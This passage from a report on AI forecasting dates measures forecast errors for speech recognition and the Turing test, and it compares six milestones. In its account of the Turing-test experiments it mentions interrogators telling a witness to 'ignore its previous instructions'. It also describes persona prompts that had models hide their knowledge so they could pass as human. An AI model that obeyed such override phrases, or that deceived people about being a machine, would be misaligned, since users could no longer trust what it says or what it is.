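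One weakness of Harpy was that it accepted only sentences that fitted a simple grammar, which left it fewer possibilities to choose between. By Reddy's figures, Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon program, got 16 percent of sentences wrong with the same grammar and 42 percent with a more complex one. The targets, as Reddy lists them, called for a grammar suited to the task but did not limit how simple it could be. Harpy also relied on sound patterns tuned to each speaker. In a separate test on strings of digits, its error rate rose from 2 to 7 percent when it used general patterns for 20 speakers, and could reach 11 percent over the telephone.

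Reddy called the result one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He had a stake in that verdict, but the result did meet the published targets on time, so the forecast error is zero. Allen Newell, whose chess forecast with Simon missed by 30 years, was one of the advisers who helped set those targets. For speech, he and his colleagues predicted what funded teams could do on a narrow task, and they specified the vocabulary, error rate and computing power. Such a forecast is much easier to get right than one about a general skill.

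When ARPA, by then called DARPA, resumed large-scale funding in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to measure success.

### From templates to probabilities

Early recognisers compared speech with stored templates, patterns of how words or parts of words should sound, and picked the closest match. Templates work badly when pronunciation varies. People stretch some sounds and shorten others, and no two people say a word in quite the same way.

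A hidden Markov model uses probabilities to handle this variation. It treats a word as a chain of states, each representing part of a sound. For each short slice of a recording, perhaps a hundredth of a second, the model has two kinds of probability:

- the chance of staying in the current state or moving to the next one
- the chance that a given state would produce the sound in that slice

The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sound. If someone speaks slowly, the best path through the model stays longer in each state. The program finds that path by working through the recording and keeping only the most probable path to each state.

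The program chooses between possible sentences with the same kind of formula that IBM researchers later used for translation, with the recorded sound in place of the French sentence. Suppose a speaker says "yesterday it" followed by an unclear word. The sound fits "is" with probability 0.03 and "was" with probability 0.02, but "was" follows those two words 30 percent of the time and "is" only 10 percent. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word, gets 0.003 for "is" and 0.006 for "was", and writes "was".

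James Baker built the first connected-speech system of this kind, Dragon, at Carnegie Mellon and demonstrated it in April 1974. It was more accurate than the group's earlier program but five to ten times slower. The builders of Harpy, the program that met ARPA's targets, kept Dragon's idea of a single network containing every permitted sentence. They dropped the probabilities of moving between states, which were part of the method that later dominated the field.

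Computers of the time were too slow for the full method. Baker and his wife Janet moved to IBM, where their 1,000-word program took about an hour to decode one sentence.

### Dictation in the 1990s

The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 to sell speech recognition. In 1990 the company released a general dictation program with a large vocabulary, but users had to pause between words. A Bell Laboratories article, *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), reported that human-level speech understanding "still eludes us".

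Late in 1993 the Bakers decided that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation. They were right, and in July 1997 they launched a program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words that let people speak without pausing. IBM released a competitor the next month, and the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. Analysts expected a worldwide market of $4 billion by 2001, which would be 20 million copies a year at $200 each.

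The Bakers' expectation has no exact error because "soon" is not a date. The analysts named a year, but they were predicting sales, not when dictation would work well enough for everyday use. If we still treat 2001 as the deadline for reliable dictation under ordinary conditions, the forecast error is at least +16 years, since noise and accents still caused trouble in 2017.

Researchers also disagreed about whether existing methods could reach human accuracy. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, introduced two papers arguing that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that gradual improvement would close the gap. He thought the gap was much larger and that closing it would require a revolution in thinking. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, wrote that machines were still significantly worse than people and that even a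 little noise could severely reduce their accuracy. This is strong evidence against Alexander Wissner-Gross's date of 1994 for human-level speech recognition.

### Word error rate and the Switchboard recordings

Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate. They align a machine's transcript with a correct one and count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). The error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

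Suppose someone says "I think it was cold in the house last night" and the machine writes "I think it is cold in house and last night". It has substituted "is" for "was", deleted "the" and inserted "and". That makes three errors in ten words, or 30 percent. Every error counts equally, so leaving out "the" raises the score as much as leaving out "not". A machine that inserts enough extra words can score above 100 percent.

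The best-known test uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers about assigned topics. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the first three results in the table. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported the September 2016 result in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*.

| Date | Developer | Word error rate, percent |
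|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3 |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2 |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0 |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2 |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5 |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1 |

Error rates stalled at about 15 percent in the mid-2000s, until neural networks brought them down. One kind of network estimates which speech sound each slice of audio contains, using more of the surrounding sound than older methods could. Another predicts the next word from all the words before it, whereas older programs used only the last few. Microsoft's 2016 system still used the states of a Markov model but scored them with neural networks.

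Levinson was right that the methods of 1995 would not be enough, although the basic designs of these networks were also decades old. Pierce was right that general speech recognition was a long way off and that a recogniser would have to guess words from context. But a program without a native speaker's intelligence could learn from transcripts and web text to make many of those guesses.

### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

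In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports its results on Switchboard and on CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and family.

To measure human accuracy, the researchers added the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription company without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and another listened and corrected it. Both transcribers heard short segments from one side of a call at a time, the same form in which the speech recogniser received the audio.

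IBM researchers thought the resulting human error rates looked too high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), they hired the company Appen to transcribe the calls more carefully. Three transcribers with good records on past projects worked independently, knowing that this was an experiment, and a senior transcriber checked each version. IBM reported the best of the three scores.

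| | Switchboard errors, percent | CallHome errors, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1 | 6.8 |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was tiny. The test has about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 words. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who worked on the Microsoft system, confirm in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that the differences on both sets were too small to be statistically significant.

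Picking the best transcriber after seeing the scores makes human accuracy look slightly better than it is, but this does not explain the CallHome result. The other two transcribers had error rates of 7.6 and 7.8 percent after checking, still far lower than either machine's. A likelier explanation is that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation and get used to the speakers. Microsoft's transcribers also left out many more words on CallHome. The results were closer on Switchboard, where IBM's system beat the weakest of the three transcribers, who had an error rate of 5.6 percent.

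IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the data used to train the systems. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped Microsoft's system. Its average error rate was 5.9 percent for the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5 percent for the four new ones. But the human transcribers, who had not been trained on any of the speakers, had similar error rates of 6.0 and 7.7 percent. The new speakers were apparently just harder to understand, although four people are too small a sample to be sure.

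In August 2017 Microsoft matched the human error rate of 5.1 percent that IBM had measured on Switchboard. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that used earlier parts of a conversation to help predict the next words, which gave it some of the context that IBM's transcribers had. The paper gives no result for CallHome, where IBM had found the much larger gap between human and machine.

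The date of parity therefore depends on how carefully the human transcribers work. In earlier measurements on similar calls, transcribers disagreed on 9.6 percent of words when they worked quickly and on 4.1 to 4.5 percent when they were extremely careful. IBM's 2015 system already had an error rate below 9.6 percent, but no system in the table reached the range for careful work. Researchers had also long cited a human error rate of 4 percent, but Stolcke and Droppo traced it to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. They point out that using more transcribers, or letting them discuss their disagreements, would lower the human error rate further.

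### Noise, accents and distant microphones

Even a clear win on Switchboard would not have satisfied A3, because each side of a Switchboard call has its own recording and the machine does not have to separate several voices in a room. In CallHome calls, a second person sometimes joined one side, but Microsoft's 2016 system assumed only one speaker per side. Its error rates for two of these secondary speakers were 37.5 and 64.7 percent.

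When Microsoft announced its 5.1 percent result, it said that machines had not yet reached human accuracy with accented speech or in noisy places with distant microphones. It said they also struggled with languages and speaking styles for which little training data existed. Microsoft had an incentive to present its system favourably, so this admission is good evidence that A3 was unmet in 2017. It doesn't show how many of these gaps later systems have closed.

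### The dates for speech recognition

In the row below, the goal is to transcribe conversation as accurately as professionals do. P2 is 1971, when ARPA's advisers set a five-year deadline for a much narrower goal. Treating that deadline as a forecast about conversation would change its error from zero to +40 years, measured to Microsoft's first parity claim.

The Switchboard results also allow a test of trend forecasting. From 2000 to 2004 the error rate fell by about one percentage point a year. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected machines to reach Microsoft's human figure of 5.9 percent in 2013, three years too early. A forecaster who assumed that the error rate would keep falling by the same proportion, about 6 percent a year, would have expected it in 2020, four years too late. Both forecasts are fairly good, but they rest on two data points, and the stall that followed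 would have made either look wrong for several years.

The row uses 1992 for P3 because Microsoft wrote in 2017 that human parity had been a research goal for 25 years, which dates the goal to about when Switchboard appeared. Starting from the 2000 test set instead would shorten the wait for A1 from 24 years to 16. The A2 date is 2017 because a rival company had set the human figure before Microsoft matched it, but this date applies only to Switchboard. The time to A3 is a minimum, counted to 2017. The last three columns are in years.

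| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P3–A1 (shortest) | P2–A2 | P1–A3 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level transcription of conversation | 1952, Bell Laboratories' digit recogniser | 1971, ARPA's five-year targets | 1992, Switchboard | 2016, Microsoft's first parity claim | 2017, Microsoft matches IBM's human figure (disputed) | Not reached by 2017 | 24 | 46 | More than 65 |

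## Conversation: Turing's prediction for the year 2000 and the tests that followed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set a harder goal than transcribing speech. A machine would have to answer typed questions on almost any subject well enough to pass for a person. Turing also gave a date for reaching this goal, making it the only one of the six that was proposed and dated in the same paper.

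### What Turing predicted

Turing started from a game in which a man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions by teleprinter from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator tries to tell which is which. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. That comparison was his criterion, and it had no fixed pass mark.

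People usually quote the numbers from a forecast later in the paper. Turing wrote that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) play the game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time. He therefore expected machines to fool interrogators in at least 30 percent of games by about 2000. The storage he specified was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he used for comparison.

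Two years later, Turing put the date much further off in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", in the mathematician Max Newman's phrase. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The two dates are compatible if passing means more than fooling an average person three times in ten for five minutes. But the 1950 game already allowed questions on almost anything, so he may also have become more cautious.

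### Comparing two witnesses or judging one

In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Guessing would be right half the time, so interrogators who pick the machine in 50 percent of games can't tell it from a person. If they pick it in 30 percent, they still identify it correctly in the other 70 percent.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. This is easier to run, but the results are harder to interpret, because a judge may tend to call nearly everyone human or nearly everyone a machine. Suppose judges call the machine human in 54 percent of games and real people human in 67 percent. The machine scores above 50 percent but still below real people. With equal numbers of each, those judges would be right 56.5 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. A two-party score therefore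 means little without the score for humans, and Turing's 30 percent has no direct equivalent in this test, since his interrogator always had a person to compare with the machine. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a website for running both kinds of test and treats the one with simultaneous chats as more robust.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, matched patterns in what people typed. If someone wrote "I am worried about my job", a program of this kind could find "I am" and ask how long the person had been worried about it. In its best-known script, ELIZA played a psychotherapist, who can reasonably answer a question with another question. People still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. According to *Who are you?* (2026), Weizenbaum objected when others read it as a candidate for Turing's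 test. PARRY, which Kenneth Colby and colleagues built in 1972, played a patient with schizophrenia, and it did face explicit tests of whether people could distinguish it from a human. Both roles excused failures to hold an ordinary conversation, so neither program is a good candidate for A1.

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1990 to 2020, formally tested whether programs could fool a panel of expert judges. The organisers gave smaller prizes every year, but *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) notes that they never awarded the grand prize, reserved for a program that passed robustly.

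In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 percent of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its gaps in knowledge and its awkward English. Proudfoot denies that it passed. The disguise is a weak reason to disqualify it, because Turing had said in the 1952 broadcast that a machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The pass mark is a better reason, because *Who are you?* stresses that the 70 percent figure was part of Turing's forecast and never his criterion for passing. The test also had only 30 judges, ten of whom were convinced, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 51 percent. Still, someone scoring the 1950 forecast can't dismiss the event just because 30 percent is a low bar,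 since Turing set that bar in the forecast.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a two-party test on a public website and analysed 4,730 games of up to five minutes each. Interrogators judged real people human 66 percent of the time and ELIZA 22 percent. For OpenAI's language model GPT-4, the figure ran from 6 to 49.7 percent depending on the prompt, the written instructions it was given. The most successful prompt described someone young and sassy who spelled badly and was poor at maths. The older GPT-3.5 never beat ELIZA. That same year, in a much larger online game with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players, people identified bots 60 percent of the time. That game had no weak program like ELIZA to show whether players were paying attention.

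In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), 500 paid participants each played one five-minute game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54 percent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 percent, ELIZA in 22 percent and real people in 67 percent. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because interrogators did no better than chance when they faced it. But GPT-4 seemed human significantly less often than people did.

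Jones and Bergen reported a five-minute three-party test in 2025, and the final version of their paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a 15-minute one. Interrogators used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at once. In the five-minute test, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 games. Some models received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others received the aim of the game, its rules and recent news, but no persona. In the 15-minute test, 205 online workers played 396 games. The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

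| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 percent of its games, significantly more than half. In earlier three-party tests, people had correctly identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

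GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent is odd for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human, because reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one person could beat another by a similar margin. They suggest that GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' expectations of a human better than the humans did.

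### Instructions, judges and time

GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 exceeded 50 percent only with the persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell from 73 to 36 percent and Llama 3.1 from 56 to 38, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 exceeded Turing's 30 percent overall, though it fell just short with the students.

Jones and Bergen argue that instructions don't invalidate the result, because every program needs some. Turing would probably have agreed, since the witness in his sample dialogue takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100. But whoever wrote the prompt deserves some of the credit for knowing what seems human. Bergen concedes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

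Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write almost all of its own prompt. They gave it the description of the game that human players received, asked it to write its own role instructions, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. The three-party test was in Finnish, and they expected the model to fail because it had less text to learn from in Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a great deal from the formal language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

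This weakens the objection that a model needs a person to invent its character. But the test was small, so the true share of wrong answers, excluding undecided verdicts, could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, much longer than in San Diego, but judges asked only about five questions on average, so the test shows little about long conversations.

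The results also depended on the judges. In San Diego, students identified the machines more often than online workers did, perhaps because they could ask about campus lunch spots and current slang. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. In the Finnish test, judges often took colloquial language as a sign that the author was human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right.

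Better judges might therefore recognize the same models as AI. In the 2023 study, interrogators became more accurate as they played more games, and none of these experiments specifically recruited experts in spotting AI. The judges' lack of expertise is not a problem under Turing's 1950 forecast, which specified an average interrogator, but it matters a great deal under a stricter standard.

Among online workers, Llama 3.1's win rate fell from 65 percent in five-minute games to 56 percent in 15-minute games, a drop small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the 15-minute games, so nobody could check whether its larger lead would last.

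Models do worse outside ordinary typed chat. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a speech-based test in which people classified 73 percent of dialogues correctly. Turing deliberately excluded voice, so this result doesn't count against his forecast. But Segersven and Henttonen cite a text-based test among rock climbers in which a language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

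Turing expected interrogators to ask about sums, chess and poetry, and he thought a machine that answered as well as a person would have a fair claim to be thinking. Today's models can often answer questions that their judges can't, so they have to appear less knowledgeable to pass as human. The 2024 prompt instructed GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. In the three-party test, interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and their results support this. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence than Turing hoped.

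### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A longer test is still to come. Ray Kurzweil, whose chess forecast was a year too late, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each, 24 times as long as Turing's five minutes. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes a further rule that a session has at least three such trials and the judges vote after the interviews.

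The bet was still open in October 2025, the latest date for which this report has its status. At that point, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning, in response to a question posed by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Users of Manifold, a prediction market, had given him 60 percent in July. These forecasts don't show that a computer can pass the test, and the San Diego results don't settle whether one can, because their longest games lasted only 15 minutes.

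### The dates for conversation

The error in Turing's forecast depends on which of his statements we score and how literally we read it.

| Forecast | Standard | Predicted year | Achieved | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 30 percent fooled, accepting the Goostman result | 2000 | 2014 | +14 |
| Turing, 1950 | 30 percent fooled in a controlled three-party test | 2000 | 2025 | +25 |
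| Turing, 1950 | The same, using no more than 10⁹ bits of storage | 2000 | Not shown by 2026 | At least +26 |
| Turing, 1952 | No questions barred, if the 2025 test is enough | 2052 or later | 2025 | −27 or further below zero |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Two-hour interviews under the bet's rules | 2029 | Open | Not yet known |

The best single figure for the 1950 forecast is +25 years, because the 2025 test kept Turing's three-party game, five-minute limit and ordinary interrogators. It did not keep his memory limit. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would fit easily within his limit, and online workers mistook it for the human in 27 percent of five-minute games, three points below Turing's 30 percent threshold. That threshold is the right one for scoring his forecast, but ELIZA's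 result shows that it is too low a standard for passing the test.

If the 2025 result also satisfies the 1952 standard, Turing's forecast for 2000 was 25 years too early and his 1952 forecast was at least 27 years too late. But if "no questions barred" requires hours of questioning by experts, it is too soon to judge the 1952 forecast.

The goal in the row below is to be indistinguishable from a person in typed conversation. A1 is GPT-4's 2024 result. Accepting Goostman's result instead would shorten the wait after the Loebner Prize to 24 years. A3 would require a machine to hold up in long conversations with skilled judges. It has not been reached, so its elapsed time is counted to 2026 and is a minimum. The last three columns are in years.

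| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P3–A1 (shortest) | P2–A2 | P1–A3 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in typed conversation | 1950, Turing's paper | 1950, Turing's forecast | 1990, Loebner Prize | 2024, GPT-4 in a two-party test | 2025, GPT-4.5 in a three-party test (with persona) | Not established | 34 | 75 | More than 76 |

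## The six cases side by side

The table below gives the dates for all six milestones. The default elapsed time runs from P1, the first published goal, to A2, when machines matched people in an agreed test. Starting at P1 covers the whole wait, and A2 is the strictest rule that machines have arguably met in every case. The shortest time uses the pair of rules that gives the smallest interval, and the longest runs from P1 to A3. The last three columns are in years.

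| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | Shortest | Default (P1–A2) | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess | 1945 | 1957 | 1980 | 1988 | 1997 | 2006 | 8 | 52 | 61 |
| Champion-level Go | 1965 | 1997 | 1987 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (disputed) | 18 | 51 | 52 |
| Professional-quality translation | 1949 | 1954 | 1966 | 2018 | 2019 (disputed) | Not reached | 52 | 70 | More than 77 |
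| Naming objects in photographs | 1966 | 1973 | 2005 | 2012 | 2015 (disputed) | Not established | 7 | 49 | More than 60 |
| Transcribing conversation | 1952 | 1971 | 1992 | 2016 | 2017 (disputed) | Not reached by 2017 | 24 | 65 | More than 65 |
| Passing for human in typed conversation | 1950 | 1950 | 1990 | 2024 | 2025 | Not established | 34 | 75 | More than 76 |
| **Median** | | | | | | | 21 | 58.5 | More than 63 |

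The default times range from 49 to 75 years. The median is 58.5 years, but no case is close to it. The nearest are chess, at 52, and speech, at 65.

Rejecting all three disputed A2 dates would give a median of more than 62 years. The chess dates are open to argument too. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, Vladimir Kramnik says he is convinced that Kasparov was still much stronger than Deep Blue in 1997, and that humans had no chance by around 2010. Using 2010 for A3 would lengthen the longest time for chess from 61 years to 65.

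In chess, Go, translation and speech, the P1 goal was easier than the one machines eventually met, so the default times for these four are longer than the time between someone first setting the harder goal and machines meeting it. In object recognition and conversation, the goal stayed roughly the same. Object recognition was the shortest of the six cases, at 49 years, and conversation was the longest, at 75.

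### Dating rule or choice of case

The next table gives the median elapsed time, in years, for each pair of rules. It leaves out A3, which machines have not clearly reached in four of the cases.

| | To A1 | To A2 |
|---|---|---|
| From P1 | 57 | 58.5 |
| From P2 | 42 | 44 |
| From P3 | 26 | 27 |

Measuring from P3 instead of P1 shortens the median by about 31 years, while measuring to A2 instead of A1 adds at most two years. The choice of endpoint matters little because, in every case except chess, machines matched people within three years of a credible demonstration. For Go, this took five months. During those months, an expert quoted by the Future of Life Institute ranked Deep Blue above AlphaGo for absolute performance because only Deep Blue had beaten the best human player in its game.

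The elapsed time depends slightly more on the choice of rule than on the choice of case. Averaged over the six cases, it is about 25 years from P3 to A1 and 60 from P1 to A2, a difference of 35 years. Averaged over the six pairs of rules, it is 32 years for chess and 62 for translation, a difference of 30. The gap between cases also depends on the rule. It is 26 years under the default but 56 from P2 to A2, where Go took 19 years and conversation 75.

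Published figures for chess show how easily people can mix these rules. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* counts 17 years from the founding of the prize (P3 to A2). Simon counted 40 years from his own forecast (P2 to A2). AI Impacts (2020) gives around 50 years, but for the time from beginner to superhuman play, regardless of the goals people had set. That last measure varies greatly between cases, since the comparable figure for image classification is three years.

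### First and last forecasts

The next table shows the error in the earliest dated forecast for each milestone and, where there is one, in a forecast made closer to the event by a specialist or a well-known bettor. Errors are in years, measured to A2, and a plus sign means the milestone came later than forecast.

| Milestone | Earliest forecast | Error | Later forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
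| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1957: by 1967 | +30 | Hyatt, 1993: 2010 to 2020 | −13 to −23 |
| Go | Hut, 1997: about 2097 or later | −81 or further below zero | Coulom, 2014: about 2024 | −8 |
| Translation | Dostert, 1954: 1957 to 1959 | +60 to +62 | – | – |
| Object recognition | Minsky and Papert, 1973: by 1976 | +39 | – | – |
| Speech | ARPA's advisers, 1971: by 1976 | 0 for their own targets, +41 for conversation | – | – |
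| Conversation | Turing, 1950: about 2000 | +25 | Kurzweil, 2002: by 2029, under stricter rules | Open |

The first forecasts for chess, translation, object recognition and conversation were far too early. This fits the first half of a common summary of AI forecasting, that the first predictions are far too early and the last ones are sometimes too late. Speech is an exception because its first forecast was for a narrow goal, which researchers met on time. Go is also an exception, since its first forecast was at least 81 years too late.

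Go is probably an exception more because of when Hut made his forecast than because of the game itself. Muehlhauser (2016) places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that many experts became more cautious after their early optimism failed. The first forecasts for chess, speech and object recognition all date from that period. Hut made his forecast 24 years after it ended, when Go programs were still weak.

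The first forecasts also look worse than they should because people remember the boldest ones. Muehlhauser found more cautious statements from the same years. In 1960, for example, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

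Only the two board games have a later forecast that we can score, so the second half of the pattern has little support. Even in chess, the later forecasts missed in both directions. A newspaper column from early 1989, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, reports that Hans Berliner, a computer-chess researcher and former world correspondence champion, confidently expected a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years. He was five years too early. In the 1993 online discussion that Phelps and Whitley took part in, Hyatt and six others predicted when a program would defeat the champion. Their predictions ranged from 1994 to "never", with a median of 2008, which was 11 years too late. The respondents were mostly hobbyists who chose to reply, so the median is weak evidence of expert opinion.

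Forecasts can also become more accurate without anyone learning much. *Computer Chess*, a history of the field, describes experts who predicted a machine champion for 1958–1968, made a second failed prediction for 1968–1978, and predicted a champion again for 1978–1988. If all three predictions were about the championship, they were 29, 19 and 9 years too early. Each was closer than the last only because it was made ten years later.

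### What the delays had in common

All six P1 dates fall between 1945 and 1966, when computers were new and researchers were listing things the machines might do. All the A2 dates except the one for chess fall between 2015 and 2025, and those five achievements relied on neural networks. The default times are similar partly because the milestones share a starting period and, apart from chess, a finishing period. The times are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. If neural networks had succeeded ten years earlier, every time except the one for chess might have been about ten years shorter.

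Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, proposed in 2016 that many breakthroughs had been delayed by a lack of data. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he asked how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time of each of six widely publicised advances.

| Advance, with his date | Age of key algorithm, years | Age of key dataset, years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
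| Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's near-human object classification, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matching people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| **Average** | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He concluded that the algorithms were often already in the literature and that better datasets might speed up breakthroughs about tenfold. He presented this as a hypothesis, which is all that six advances chosen for their publicity could support.

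Some of his dates are doubtful. His opening example, in which two founders of AI expected in 1967 to solve vision in a summer, misstates both the year and the ambition of Papert's 1966 memo. His 1994 date for speech is a more serious problem, because machines still made far more errors than people then. If we instead use Microsoft's 2017 result and treat Switchboard, from 1992, as the key dataset, that dataset was 25 years old, and the average dataset age rises from 2.7 years to 6.3. But the median rises only from 2.5 years to 3, so most of his pattern still holds.

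His choice of "key" inputs is harder to defend, because he made it knowing which projects had succeeded. For chess he picked a 1983 refinement of tree search and a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. Shannon had published the basic search method in 1950, which would make the algorithm 47 years old when Deep Blue won in 1997. Deep Blue also relied mainly on fast search, so it is odd to treat the games as the missing input.

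Even with perfect dates, a short gap between a dataset and a milestone would not show that a lack of data had caused the delay. Google gathered its text in the same year that it announced its translation results, presumably because it already had a method and computers that could use so much text. When a team collects data for its own project, the gap will nearly always be short. The same bias makes P3 a late starting date.

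Wissner-Gross also suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough to pass the Turing test within a few years, given the right conversations to learn from. GPT-4.5 passed a three-party test nine years later, after training on huge amounts of text. But it used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so not all of its algorithms were available when he wrote.

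His comparison leaves out the growth of computing power, which Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured for chess and Go. They collected records of programs' strength and of the computing power each one used, then fitted a line relating the two. For chess, the line is:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions examined per second)

Each tenfold increase in speed therefore goes with 242 more rating points. For Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second, the formula gives 2,500, close to its actual rating of 2552. Computing power in chess grew by about 38 percent a year, or tenfold every seven years. At that rate, the formula gives a gain of 34 points a year, most of the 37.6 points a year that programs gained.

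| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the analysis | 31 | 104 |
| Rating gain per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained by computing power, percent | 88 | 49 |
| The same share when the ratings are also on a logarithmic scale, percent | 80 | 63 |

These percentages describe how closely the programs follow the line, and they can exaggerate what hardware contributed. Computers got faster over the same decades in which programmers wrote better software, and the calculation counts any improvement that happened alongside the growth in computing power as an effect of it. Thompson and colleagues accept that statistics like these would not normally establish a cause. They rely instead on experiments in which people ran the same methods with more computing power, and on builders' continued willingness to pay for bigger machines. They also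 say their estimate implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

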